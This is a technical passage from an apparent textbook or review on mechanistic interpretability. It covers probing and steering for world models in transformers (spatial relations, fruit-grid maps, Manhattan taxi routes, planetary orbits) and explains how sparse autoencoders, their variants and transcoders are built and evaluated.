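Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked whether a newer and more typical model, Llama 3.2, arranges described objects in something like a three-dimensional space. Their prompts described simple arrangements in short sentences, for example a cup above a table with a book to the cup's left. If the model has such a space, "above" and "below" should be opposite directions in it, and "above" and "left" should be at right angles. The direction for "diagonally above and to the right" should also be close to the sum of two simpler ones:

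above-right ≈ above + right

The researchers compared the two sides of this formula using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average over four diagonal relations was 0.99 after they reduced the activations to the few dimensions that best separated the relations, and only 0.40 in the full activation space. That is still far more than two random directions would give in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it also means that most of what the model represents about "diagonally above and to the right" lies outside those few dimensions.

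Linear probes identified the relations almost perfectly. This is much less surprising than the Othello result, because the prompt contains the word "above" or "left", and a model could keep track of that word without representing where anything is. It is doubtful that such a representation is "learned" in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense, since a simple read-out of the input could recover the same information.

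The steering experiment has a similar weakness. Just before the model answered a question about where an object was, the researchers added the direction for one relation to the residual stream. The model gave the intended answer in all 100 trials for each of "above", "below" and "left", in 79 for "right", in 62 for "in front" and in only 5 for "behind". Tehenan and colleagues suggest that phrases of several tokens, such as "in front of", are harder to steer, but that explanation fits poorly with "behind", a single word that had the worst result. The successes show that the directions affect the output, but not that the model uses a spatial layout, because a direction that only makes the word "left" more likely would pass the same test.

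A better experiment would change one relation and test the effect on another. If the book is to the left of the cup and the cup is to the left of the lamp, the book must be to the left of the lamp. If the cup then moves to the right of the lamp, the book could be on either side of the lamp. Tehenan and colleagues did not test such consequences, and they studied only fixed arrangements.

### Maps built from a prompt

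A cup and a table are at least familiar objects with familiar relations between them. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, studied worlds that exist only in the prompt. In one version of their task, each point of a 4 × 4 grid has the name of a fruit. One row might be

apple – lime – plum – fig

The model's prompt is only a long list of fruits, naming the one at each point on a walk through a hidden grid. Each step goes to a neighbouring point, so "lime" may follow "apple" but "fig" may not. Earlier work had found that, with a long enough list, models arrange the fruits in their activations according to the grid. This arrangement can't come from knowledge about fruit, because the next prompt can put the same fruits in different places.

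The prompt then gives the model a few pairs, such as "lime" and "fig", that are two steps apart in the same direction. The model should continue the pattern from "apple" with "plum". The examples have to define the direction because a grid turned on its side, where "right" would mean something else, would produce the same kind of list. Lepori and colleagues found that models with public weights did poorly on tasks of this kind even when their activations encoded the relations among the words. The best closed reasoning models they tested couldn't do it reliably either.

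A probe on such a model would find a map of the fruits, but the model can't use that map to work out the answer. By the definition used here, the map is therefore not a world model, at least for this task. Someone who looked only at the probe's result might still conclude that the model has a world model of the grid.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found that nine models from seven families answered more accurately when they were first shown complete solved problems, each with its own list of fruits, example pairs and answer. Every problem used a grid of the same shape but put the fruits in different places, so the model couldn't copy an answer. The gains became smaller as the number of solved problems grew. Solved problems that used grids of a different shape also helped.

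The worked examples don't seem to help the model build a better map. Probes identified neighbouring fruits about equally well with no examples and with 32. With more examples, the map moved within the activation space, in a direction nearly at right angles to the space it had occupied before, and probes trained on prompts with examples couldn't recover the map from prompts without them.

Matsutani and colleagues then removed the map from the activations and compared the damage with the effect of removing an unrelated part of the same size. The extra damage from removing the map was greater when the prompt contained worked examples, which is causal evidence that the model relied more on the map in those cases. They propose that the move puts the map where later layers can read it. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the move as the cause, since the examples might also change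 how later layers use a map they could already read.

The move also makes negative results from probes harder to trust. A researcher who trained a probe only on prompts with worked examples and applied it to the plain prompts might conclude that the model had built no map for them, even though a probe trained on the plain prompts finds one.

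## When behaviour suggests a broken map: Manhattan streets and planetary orbits

Behaviour can also make a model's internal map look worse than it is. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to give driving directions in Manhattan, and the routes seemed to come from a badly muddled street map. In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the best of these models and found an accurate map.

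### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues took pickup and drop-off points from New York taxi records and generated routes on a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of moves, such as north or south-west, followed by an end marker. The training data included no coordinates or street names. One model was trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the city.

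All three models did well on ordinary tests. On new trips, 96% to 99% of their routes were legal from start to finish, and the shortest-path model found the shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe recovered the taxi's current intersection from the last layer with 91% to 99% accuracy, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

The *compression test* is harder. Suppose one taxi goes north and then east, another goes east and then north, and they reach the same corner with the same destination. The same moves are now open to both. The researchers sampled 30 complete continuations from the model after the first route, then checked whether the model gave every move in them a probability above 1% after the second route. The pair failed if any move fell below that threshold. The test is so strict that if each continuation had an independent 2.3% chance of failing, half of all pairs would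 fail. It needs a threshold because a language model gives every token some probability. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* proposes a method that doesn't need one.

A companion test checks for the opposite error. For routes that end at different corners, it measures the share of differences in allowed continuations that the model detected. The random-walk model detected nearly all of them, while the other two detected only 20% and 24%.

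In the *detour test*, the researchers replaced some of the model's moves along a route with random legal moves or, in a harsher version, with the legal move to which the model assigned the lowest probability. The destination always remained reachable.

| Training routes | Legal next moves | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% random detours | Valid routes, 75% random detours |
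|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with altered lengths | about 100% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 74% |

Even the random-walk model failed the compression test half the time, although it always passed when the researchers compared only the next move. With the harsher detours at 75%, only 51% of its routes were valid.

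The researchers also rebuilt the street map that each model's routes implied. Their program used real streets wherever they fitted a route. When a model made an impossible move, the program added the false street that let the route continue for longest. The random-walk model's map had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. To check whether a few random mistakes could have caused this, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's. The map rebuilt from those routes was much closer to the real one. The researchers concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

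### Manhattan inside the model

Beckmann and colleagues studied the random-walk model, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. For each intersection, they averaged the residual stream over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get one direction per intersection. They then located the taxi on new rides by finding the direction that best matched the activations at layer 18. For 99.6% of intersections, this method was right at least 90% of the time.

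These directions also reflect the city's layout. A linear read-out predicted the latitude and longitude of intersections left out of its training with an R² of 0.988, compared with about 0.5 for a network with random weights. But Beckmann and colleagues don't show that the model uses this layout.

The researchers do show that the model uses its representations of intersections, through an intervention called *teleportation*. Suppose the taxi is one block south of its destination, so it should go north. The researchers subtract the direction for the taxi's current intersection from the residual stream and add the direction for the intersection one block west of the destination. If the model uses its internal location, it should now go east. It made the predicted move in 93% of 200 such scenes, compared with 8% when the researchers used the directions of random intersections and 0% without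 the edit. In a larger test of 4,202 intersections, the edit worked in more than half of the scenes for 94.0% of the intersections.

A street map also needs the connections between intersections, so Beckmann and colleagues ran two tests for them. In the first, they inserted the direction for one intersection into an otherwise averaged prompt, gave the model a move, and checked which of 4,516 intersection directions grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. In the second, they trained a linear probe for each of the eight possible moves to predict where that move would lead. On intersections left out of training, the probes were right 89.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% for probes trained on shuffled answers. The second result is a little less convincing than it looks, because a probe might partly rely on the city's layout by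 learning roughly where one block north is. The first test doesn't have this weakness, since it involves no trained probe.

The model also keeps a running record of the taxi's location, unlike CodeLlama, which kept no running inventory of its boxes. It computes the current intersection largely from its records of recent ones. When the researchers erased those records on rides of about 30 moves, their accuracy in reading the current location fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they kept the records for the last six positions, accuracy was 91.7%.

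To choose among the legal moves, the model uses what Beckmann and colleagues call a *goal compass*, a plane in activation space where the angle gives the direction of the destination, with a typical error of 18°. Turning the compass sent the taxi in the chosen direction. When the researchers removed it, the share of rides reaching destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. More than 99% of moves were still legal, so a model can fail to reach its destination even when it has learned the streets.

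### How an accurate map leads to illegal moves

The errors arise mainly because the model stores its intersections in superposition. Many of the 4,516 directions overlap considerably because most of the variation among them lies in only 244 dimensions.

Suppose the taxi is at intersection A, and the direction for another intersection, B, has an overlap of 0.65 with A's. If A has a strength of 10, interference alone gives B a reading of 6.5, which is 3.5 below A's. If A's strength drops to 4, B's reading is 2.6, only 1.4 below, and a little noise can push it above A's. The model then favours moves that are legal at B.

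This often does no harm, because the model tends to represent intersections that have the same legal moves with similar directions. Beckmann and colleagues call this *affordance packing*. After a small slip, the next move is usually still legal, and the model can use its record of recent positions to correct the taxi's location. After a larger slip, the model places the taxi at an intersection with different exits and sends it down a street that doesn't exist. This also explains why the random errors in the original control experiment produced a better map. When the model misplaces the taxi, its moves fit a different part of Manhattan, so a program that reconstructs streets from those moves adds some very odd ones to the map.

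Slips are most common in situations that were rare in training. Training rides typically started 9 moves from the destination, while the trips used to rebuild the map typically started 32 moves away. In the reanalysis, the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go in 0.1% of the states in ordinary rides and 5.4% of those in the long test rides. But such states accounted for 57.4% of the rides that ended with an illegal move. Removing the noise from the location signal just before an illegal move cut the probability of such moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

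The other tests have the same problem. A forced detour doesn't immediately disturb the model's representation of the taxi's location, but a long series of them takes the taxi far from its destination along a very unlikely route. In the compression test, Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes and found that the model had the right location at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed. When they kept the routes fixed and changed only the destination, the score was 0.983 for destinations up to four moves away and 0.167 for those more than 60 moves away. The test was meant to detect a failure to recognise that two routes had led to the same place, but a low score mostly reflects problems later in the ride.

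A high compression score can be equally misleading, because a model can produce the same wrong continuations after two different routes. Early in training, a smaller model had a compression score of 0.404 when only 1.8% of its long rides stayed on real streets.

These findings don't contradict the original results. The random-walk model still fails Vafa and colleagues' behavioural criterion for a world model, but their inference from the bad routes to a bad internal map doesn't hold for this model.

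### Where the first verdict still fits

If losing its place were the model's only problem, telling it where it is should fix nearly everything. Beckmann and colleagues tried this by adding the correct intersection's direction after every move:

| Test of the random-walk model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Long rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Harsh detours, rides that reach the goal | 63.1% | 71.9% |
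| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

This removed about two thirds of the failures on long rides, so location errors are clearly a cause of the bad routes. But it removed less than a quarter of the failures in the detour test. Perhaps the added signal was sometimes too weak to overcome the noise. The model also failed in another way, by stopping in the wrong place on about 11% of detour rides.

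The models trained on the two kinds of shortest path are much worse. The researchers could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in one and 17.1% in the other, and teleportation worked more than half the time at a similarly small share of intersections. The probes for streets were right 23.5% and 12.2% of the time. Both models still have a working goal compass, so they may navigate with a sense of direction and a patchy knowledge of the streets. The original conclusion that the map is incoherent seems about right for these two models.

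The figures depend on how one reads the activations. In the model trained on true shortest paths, a trained probe identified the location 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the averaging method. But teleportation worked only 20.5% of the time with the probe's directions, compared with 35.5% with the averaged directions. The model seems to contain more information about its location than it uses.

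The variety of routes probably matters more than the amount of training. The random-walk model learned from far more routes, but the model trained on altered street lengths processed more tokens in total, about 8.4 billion against 4.7 billion, and still has a poor map. Someone who only takes the best route never learns what happens after a wrong turn. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where the network trained on random legal games had a compression score of 0.98 and the one trained on tournament games scored 0.00.

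More training does help. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models on the same random walks, going through the data six times instead of once. With random detours at 75%, an ordinary transformer completed 85% of its routes. A model trained with their NextLat method, which adds the task of predicting its own next internal state, completed 95%. These models navigated better mostly because they used their maps more reliably. Beckmann and colleagues found that the maps were about as good as the large model's, but the ordinary small model lost its place about a third as often as the large model, and the NextLat model about a sixth as often.

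A similar change in training may help with shortest paths. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that models had more consistent internal states and handled detours better when they were trained to predict several tokens ahead, with their internal states tied to the real continuations. The detour test was gentle, though, because it replaced only 1% of moves.

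### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied a harder kind of world model, one that includes the laws behind what happens. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each given as a sequence of planet positions around a star. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. But Kepler predicted orbits without Newton's mechanics, so accurate predictions alone don't show whether the network had learned anything like them.

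They tested this through the network's *inductive bias*, meaning the kind of pattern it tends to pick up when a few examples leave many patterns possible. Someone who thinks about planets in terms of masses, positions and velocities should find it easy to learn a new quantity that depends on those things. The test is simplest to follow in Othello, where the researchers also applied it:

1. Label every board position 0 or 1 by tossing a coin.
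2. Train the network a little further on 100 move sequences, each with the label of the board it leads to.
3. Record the network's answers for other sequences.
4. Start again from the original network with new coin tosses, and repeat 100 times.

Two move sequences should get the same answer if they lead to the same board, and often different answers if they don't. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the researchers' Othello transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An identical network with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

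For planets, the new quantity was a weighted sum of masses, relative positions and velocities. The researchers compared the network with a simple predictor that had direct access to these numbers. The network did poorly, often giving similar answers for very different situations and different answers for nearly identical ones.

They then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law is

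F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. After seeing 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest badly. After further training on about 10,000 simulated systems, the researchers used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described its predictions. In one sample, the result was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

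which doesn't contain the distance at all. Each of five samples gave a different formula. When the researchers applied the same procedure to a predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law all five times.

A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so no network could work out the mass from the positions. This arguably made the test unfair, but the researchers had partly allowed for it. In the experiment that produced the formulas, they gave the network two true force values from each test system, so that it only had to learn the effect of distance. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and it did no better.

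The Othello results are more puzzling, because there is so much evidence that a similar network uses an internal board. In the same study, researchers trained the networks to predict which player had more discs. The one with Othello training got 95.6% right, against 75.4% for the one without, so Othello training had taught the network something useful about boards, even though the coin-toss test barely detected it. The network also gave more similar answers for different boards when those boards allowed the same legal moves. The researchers take this as a sign that it had learned a coarser grouping in place of the real board. But the Manhattan model groups its intersections in much the same way and still distinguishes nearly all of them, so the grouping alone doesn't show that the finer detail is missing.

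In a small test of chatbots, most of the answers were equally poor. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions in an orbit and 10 of the 450 force values, without saying that these were forces, and asked for the rest. All three models could have stated Newton's law, so they either failed to recognise that it applied or failed to do the calculations. MIT quotes Vafa as saying that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go".

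### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the orbit network's failure to how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Neighbouring bins started out with unrelated vectors, so the network had to learn which positions were close together, and it did so only roughly. The best linear read-out of a coordinate from the token vectors had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. The explanation is plausible because a network can't calculate the force between two bodies without an accurate distance between them. However, Liu and colleagues read only the token vectors, and later layers may contain a finer map.

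They then trained new networks on exact coordinates. During training they added some noise to the past positions, so that the networks learned to cope with their own small errors. How many past positions a network could see turned out to matter a great deal:

| Positions visible to the network | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

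The network seems to fit an ellipse to a long history of positions and continue the curve, as Kepler did, but it computes something like Newton's gravitational force when given only two positions. The ellipse method gave better long-range predictions because it is less sensitive to noise.

The reason is visible in the equation for moving a planet forward by a short time step:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

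A planet moves on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1. One time step of 0.2 ago it was at (0.980, −0.199), and now it is at (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it back by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is the next position on the true orbit. Given the last two positions, a network only has to work out the acceleration to predict the next one. If it has no other input, it can hardly predict well without computing something very close to the force.

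So Liu and colleagues show that a transformer can learn the force when its designers remove the alternative, but their results with a long history suggest that it wouldn't otherwise. All their orbits were around a star of the same mass, so the networks never had to learn how force depends on mass. The evidence also comes only from linear probes, which don't test whether the networks use the force they encode. Researchers could test that by changing the encoded force and checking whether the predicted path bends accordingly.

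If the long-history network uses its ellipses to predict, it has a world model in the broad sense, as Kelvin's tide machine does, although neither represents forces. Failing a test for Newton's laws rules out one particular world model, but the network may well have another.

### Finding the fault

When a model goes wrong, the fault may lie in what it represents, in where it places itself, or in how it uses the two. The Manhattan experiments suggest how to tell these apart, because each fault leaves different traces:

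| Fault | Location in the activations | Effect of supplying the correct location |
|---|---|---|
| The street map is wrong | May be correct | The illegal move remains |
| The taxi is in the wrong place on the map | Wrong or weak | The moves become legal |
| The model chooses badly among legal moves | Correct | The taxi still misses its destination |

In practice the faults can occur together, as they probably do in the shortest-path models.

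Nobody has yet diagnosed the failures of large language models on similar tests in this way. Vafa and colleagues also gave chatbots puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved all the puzzles that fully specified the seating, and the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 solved 98%. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, the models often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and their compression scores were only 0.21 and 0.25. The models may have no internal record of the possible seatings, or they may have one and use it unreliably. Llama 3's weights are public, so researchers could look for such a record the way Beckmann and colleagues looked for intersections.

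## How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Beckmann and colleagues knew what to look for inside the Manhattan model because the city has a fixed list of intersections. Nobody has such a list for a chatbot. Researchers can train a probe for any property they think of, but they may think of the wrong one, as they did with Othello when they looked for black and white discs instead of "mine" and "yours". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that doesn't need a list. It learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and people work out afterwards what each direction might stand for.

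### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

Another method that doesn't need a list is to check what activates each neuron, but a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An older image-recognition network has a neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

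Superposition would explain such mixtures, but they can occur without it. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which usually only one neuron was active at a time, and individual neurons still responded to unrelated things.

Because training rewards better predictions, it can favor a neuron that responds to several contexts over one that responds to only one. Suppose that text comes in four equally common contexts, each with its own next token, and that a model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to the first context, the model can predict the next token with certainty there but must split its prediction evenly among three tokens everywhere else, so its average cross-entropy loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron responds to the first two contexts, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

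These examples led Bricken and colleagues to stop trying to build models with readable neurons and to look for readable directions in ordinary models instead. The examples don't show how common badly mixed neurons are in large models.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is present in an activation vector, and the decoder tries to rebuild the vector from those strengths. With a dictionary of n features, the formulas are:

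fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

- x is the activation vector at one token and one place in the model.
- wᵢ is a list of encoder weights for feature i, as long as x, and wᵢ · x is the dot product of the two.
- bᵢ is a single number, the feature's bias, which raises or lowers its reading.
- ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
- fᵢ is the strength of feature i, which is active if fᵢ is above zero.
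- dᵢ is the direction of feature i, a vector of length 1. These n directions are the dictionary.
- c is a constant vector, the same for every input.
- x̂ is the reconstruction, and ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared length of the difference between it and x.
- λ sets how heavily the loss penalises the use of features.

The penalty on the sum of the strengths, called the L1 penalty, pushes most strengths to zero. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but a tiny change to the weights usually leaves that number unchanged, so this penalty would not indicate how to adjust the weights during training.

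The directions need a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues instead prevented this by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction.

Training works roughly as follows. The figures come from Bricken and colleagues and from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), which describes a revised recipe:

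1. Run the language model on a large sample of text and record its activations at one place. Bricken and colleagues took 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages, which gave them 10 billion vectors.
2. Shuffle the vectors so that each batch comes from many different texts.
3. Start with random directions and, in the revised recipe, set each feature's encoder weights to match its direction.
4. Encode and decode a few thousand vectors and compute the average loss.
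5. Adjust the SAE's weights slightly to reduce the loss, leaving the language model as it is.
6. Repeat 200,000 to a million times with new vectors.

Training a sparse autoencoder requires no labeled data. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that it also takes orders of magnitude less computing than training the language model did, although the amount rises steeply with the size of the dictionary.

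The encoder is deliberately simple. There are stronger algorithms for working out which features make up a vector, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover information the model itself can't access, a concern that also applies to powerful probes. An SAE's encoder is about as capable as the part of a transformer layer that processes each vector separately.

### A worked example with three directions

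This example reuses the three directions in a plane, 120° apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). They make up the whole dictionary. The encoder weights equal the directions, and there are no biases or constant vector.

| Input | As a vector | Dot products with A, B, C | Strengths | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 of A | (0.8, 0) | 0.8, −0.4, −0.4 | 0.8, 0, 0 | (0.8, 0) |
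| 0.8 of A and 0.8 of B | (0.4, 0.69) | 0.4, 0.4, −0.8 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | (0.2, 0.35) |

The SAE rebuilds the first input exactly. For the second, it finds the right two features, but interference again halves their strengths, so it recovers only half of the vector.

Doubling the encoder weights would fix the second case, but then 0.8 of A on its own would give a strength of 1.6. Training therefore finds a compromise that fits the more common case better. So SAEs, like superposition, work well only if few features are active at once or their directions hardly overlap. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had up to 34 million features, but fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

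The penalty also affects which features the SAE learns. Reconstructing the second input exactly from A and B takes strengths that add up to 1.6. A fourth direction halfway between them, (0.5, 0.87), could reconstruct it alone with a strength of 0.8, which would reduce the penalty. If A and B often occur together, training may therefore give the pair its own feature, even if the model treats them as separate concepts. Experiments on toy models have produced such combined features. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open question whether SAEs do the same in real language models.

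### How sparse and how large

Researchers have to choose λ and the size of the dictionary themselves. The effect of λ is easy to see in Anthropic's results for a four-layer transformer, with 131,072 features in each dictionary:

| λ | Active features per token | Normalised reconstruction error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 0.095 | 96% |
| 5 | 33 | 0.163 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.255 | 84% |

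For the last column, researchers replace the language model's real activations with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. The usual scale runs from 0%, where the predictions are as bad as with the activations set to zero, to 100%, where they are no worse than the original model's.

These percentages overstate how well an SAE works, because they compare it with setting the activations to zero, which ruins the model. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and it scored 98.2%. Yet with the SAE's reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing, so what the SAE left out evidently mattered a good deal.

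A larger dictionary reduces the error and gives rarer things their own directions, but it takes more compute to train. For a vector of 10,000 numbers, a dictionary 100 times as large has a million features. Each feature has 10,000 encoder weights and a direction of 10,000 numbers, which makes 20 billion numbers in all. Bricken and colleagues thought training at this scale might take more compute than training the original model. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

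Low error isn't enough, because a sparse autoencoder can achieve it without explaining anything about the model. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every vector perfectly with one active feature, by having an entry for each vector. That dictionary would be a lookup table, like the printed tide table.

### Dead features and shrinkage

Many features in a large dictionary are never active. If a feature's reading is below zero for every input, its strength is always zero and small changes to its encoder weights don't change that, so ordinary training can't make it active again. Templeton and colleagues call a feature *dead* if it wasn't active on any of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features were dead in their dictionary of 1 million, 35% in the one of 4 million and 65% in the one of 34 million, which leaves about 12 million live features in the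 largest. A feature for something that appears once in 100 million tokens would probably count as dead too.

Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead features by *resampling* them. At four points during training, they reset any feature that hadn't been active in the last 12,500 steps so that it pointed towards an input the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues instead added a term to the loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones, and they started training with each feature's encoder weights matching its direction. Up to 90% of their features died without such measures, but only 7% were dead in the dictionary of 16 million trained with them.

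The other well-known fault, *shrinkage*, comes from the L1 penalty. In the worked example, a strength of 0.8 rebuilds the first input exactly, but it doesn't give the lowest loss. With λ = 0.1, the loss for a strength of f is

(0.8 − f)² + 0.1 × f

The loss is 0.08 at f = 0.8 and 0.0775 at f = 0.75, so training favours 0.75. In general, the strength comes out too low by λ/2. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of λ = 1, where a true strength of 1 comes out as ½.

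Scaling the strengths back up afterwards only partly fixes the problem. When Gao and colleagues recalculated the best strengths for the features that were already active, the reconstruction improved but was still worse than that of SAEs trained without the penalty. The penalty presumably also distorts the learned directions.

### Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka

The original encoder determines which features are active and how strong they are in a single step, while most SAE variants separate the two. The *gated* SAE uses one set of readings for each, and the penalty applies only to the set that determines which features are active. It needed about half as many active features as the original design for a similar reconstruction.

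*TopK* SAEs have no penalty. They keep the k largest readings and set the rest to zero. *JumpReLU* SAEs, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced for language models, give each feature its own threshold. A reading below the threshold becomes zero, and a reading above it stays as it is. Here is what each rule does to three readings, of which the smallest is only interference:

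| Rule | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| ReLU with a bias of −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| TopK with k = 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A negative bias removes interference but also weakens the activations of features that are really present. JumpReLU avoids this weakening. TopK lets researchers set the number of active features directly, but that number is the same for every token, so a comma gets as many as a technical term. Gao and colleagues, who chose TopK, acknowledge that this is probably not ideal.

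JumpReLU SAEs penalise the number of active features instead of their total strength, even though that number changes only in jumps. This is possible because the average loss over many inputs changes smoothly with the threshold, and researchers can estimate the rate of change from readings very close to the threshold.

In tests on Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as gated and TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. Anthropic also confirmed that gated and TopK SAEs improve on the original design. But when people and a language model judged randomly chosen features, those from all three newer designs were about equally easy to interpret. The newer designs mainly make the reconstruction more accurate, which doesn't necessarily mean they find better concepts.

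*Matryoshka* SAEs address a fault called *absorption*, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role. Every comma is a punctuation mark, so an SAE with a comma feature and a punctuation feature should activate both on a comma. But training favors fewer active features, so the SAE builds the general part into the comma feature's direction and leaves the punctuation feature at zero. The "punctuation" feature then responds to full stops and colons but misses commas. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reproduced absorption in artificial data in which the true features were known. In an ordinary SAE, the general feature switched off whenever a more specific one was active.

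A Matryoshka SAE orders its features and has to reconstruct the input several times, using only the first m₁ of them, then the first m₂, and so on up to the whole dictionary:

reconstruction loss = error with the first m₁ + error with the first m₂ + … + error with all n

The first group has to reconstruct the input without the comma feature, so its punctuation feature has to respond to commas as well. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that this training greatly reduced absorption on Gemma 2 2B and kept the reconstruction competitive, but does not fully fix the faults of SAEs.

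### How a feature gets its label

Training produces features as numbered directions without names. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) mentions interpreting a feature by finding the inputs that activate it most, or by changing it and seeing what the model does.

Bricken and colleagues tested a feature that seemed to respond to Arabic script in two ways. They first checked which tokens activated it. Only 0.13% of the tokens in their data were Arabic, but Arabic made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. Arabic's share was 98% where the feature was strong and only 25% where it was barely active, so a label based on the top examples alone would describe the weak activations badly. They then removed the feature while the model was processing Arabic text, and the model's predictions of the Arabic tokens got worse. This is independent evidence, because the SAE's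 training didn't use the model's output.

Nobody can describe millions of features by hand, so researchers use a second language model. Bricken and colleagues used Claude 2, giving it 49 pieces of text for each feature, along with the feature's strength on each token. Ten came from the feature's strongest activations. Another ten contained the same key tokens in other contexts, which helps to distinguish a feature for "stop" in general from one that needs "don't stop". The rest came from weaker activations or random text. The researchers also gave Claude 2 the output tokens that the feature made more or less likely, and it then wrote a short description.

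In a new conversation, Claude 2 predicted the feature's strength on 60 other pieces of text from the description alone. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. McDougall and colleagues use a simpler test, in which the second model reads the description and sorts a shuffled list of texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't. A good score means that the description helps predict when the feature is active, but it doesn't establish that the label names one of the model's own concepts.

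### Transcoders

An SAE breaks down a model's activations at one point into features. It doesn't show how the model computes later activations from earlier ones. If a model works out 2 × (3 + 5), one SAE might find features for 3 and 5 at an early layer and another might find a feature for 8 at a later layer, but neither would show the addition.

A *transcoder* approximates a step of the computation. It usually stands in for the part of a layer that comes after attention, known as the MLP. The formulas are nearly the same as for an SAE, but the target is different:

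SAE: input x, target x

Transcoder: input x, target MLP(x)

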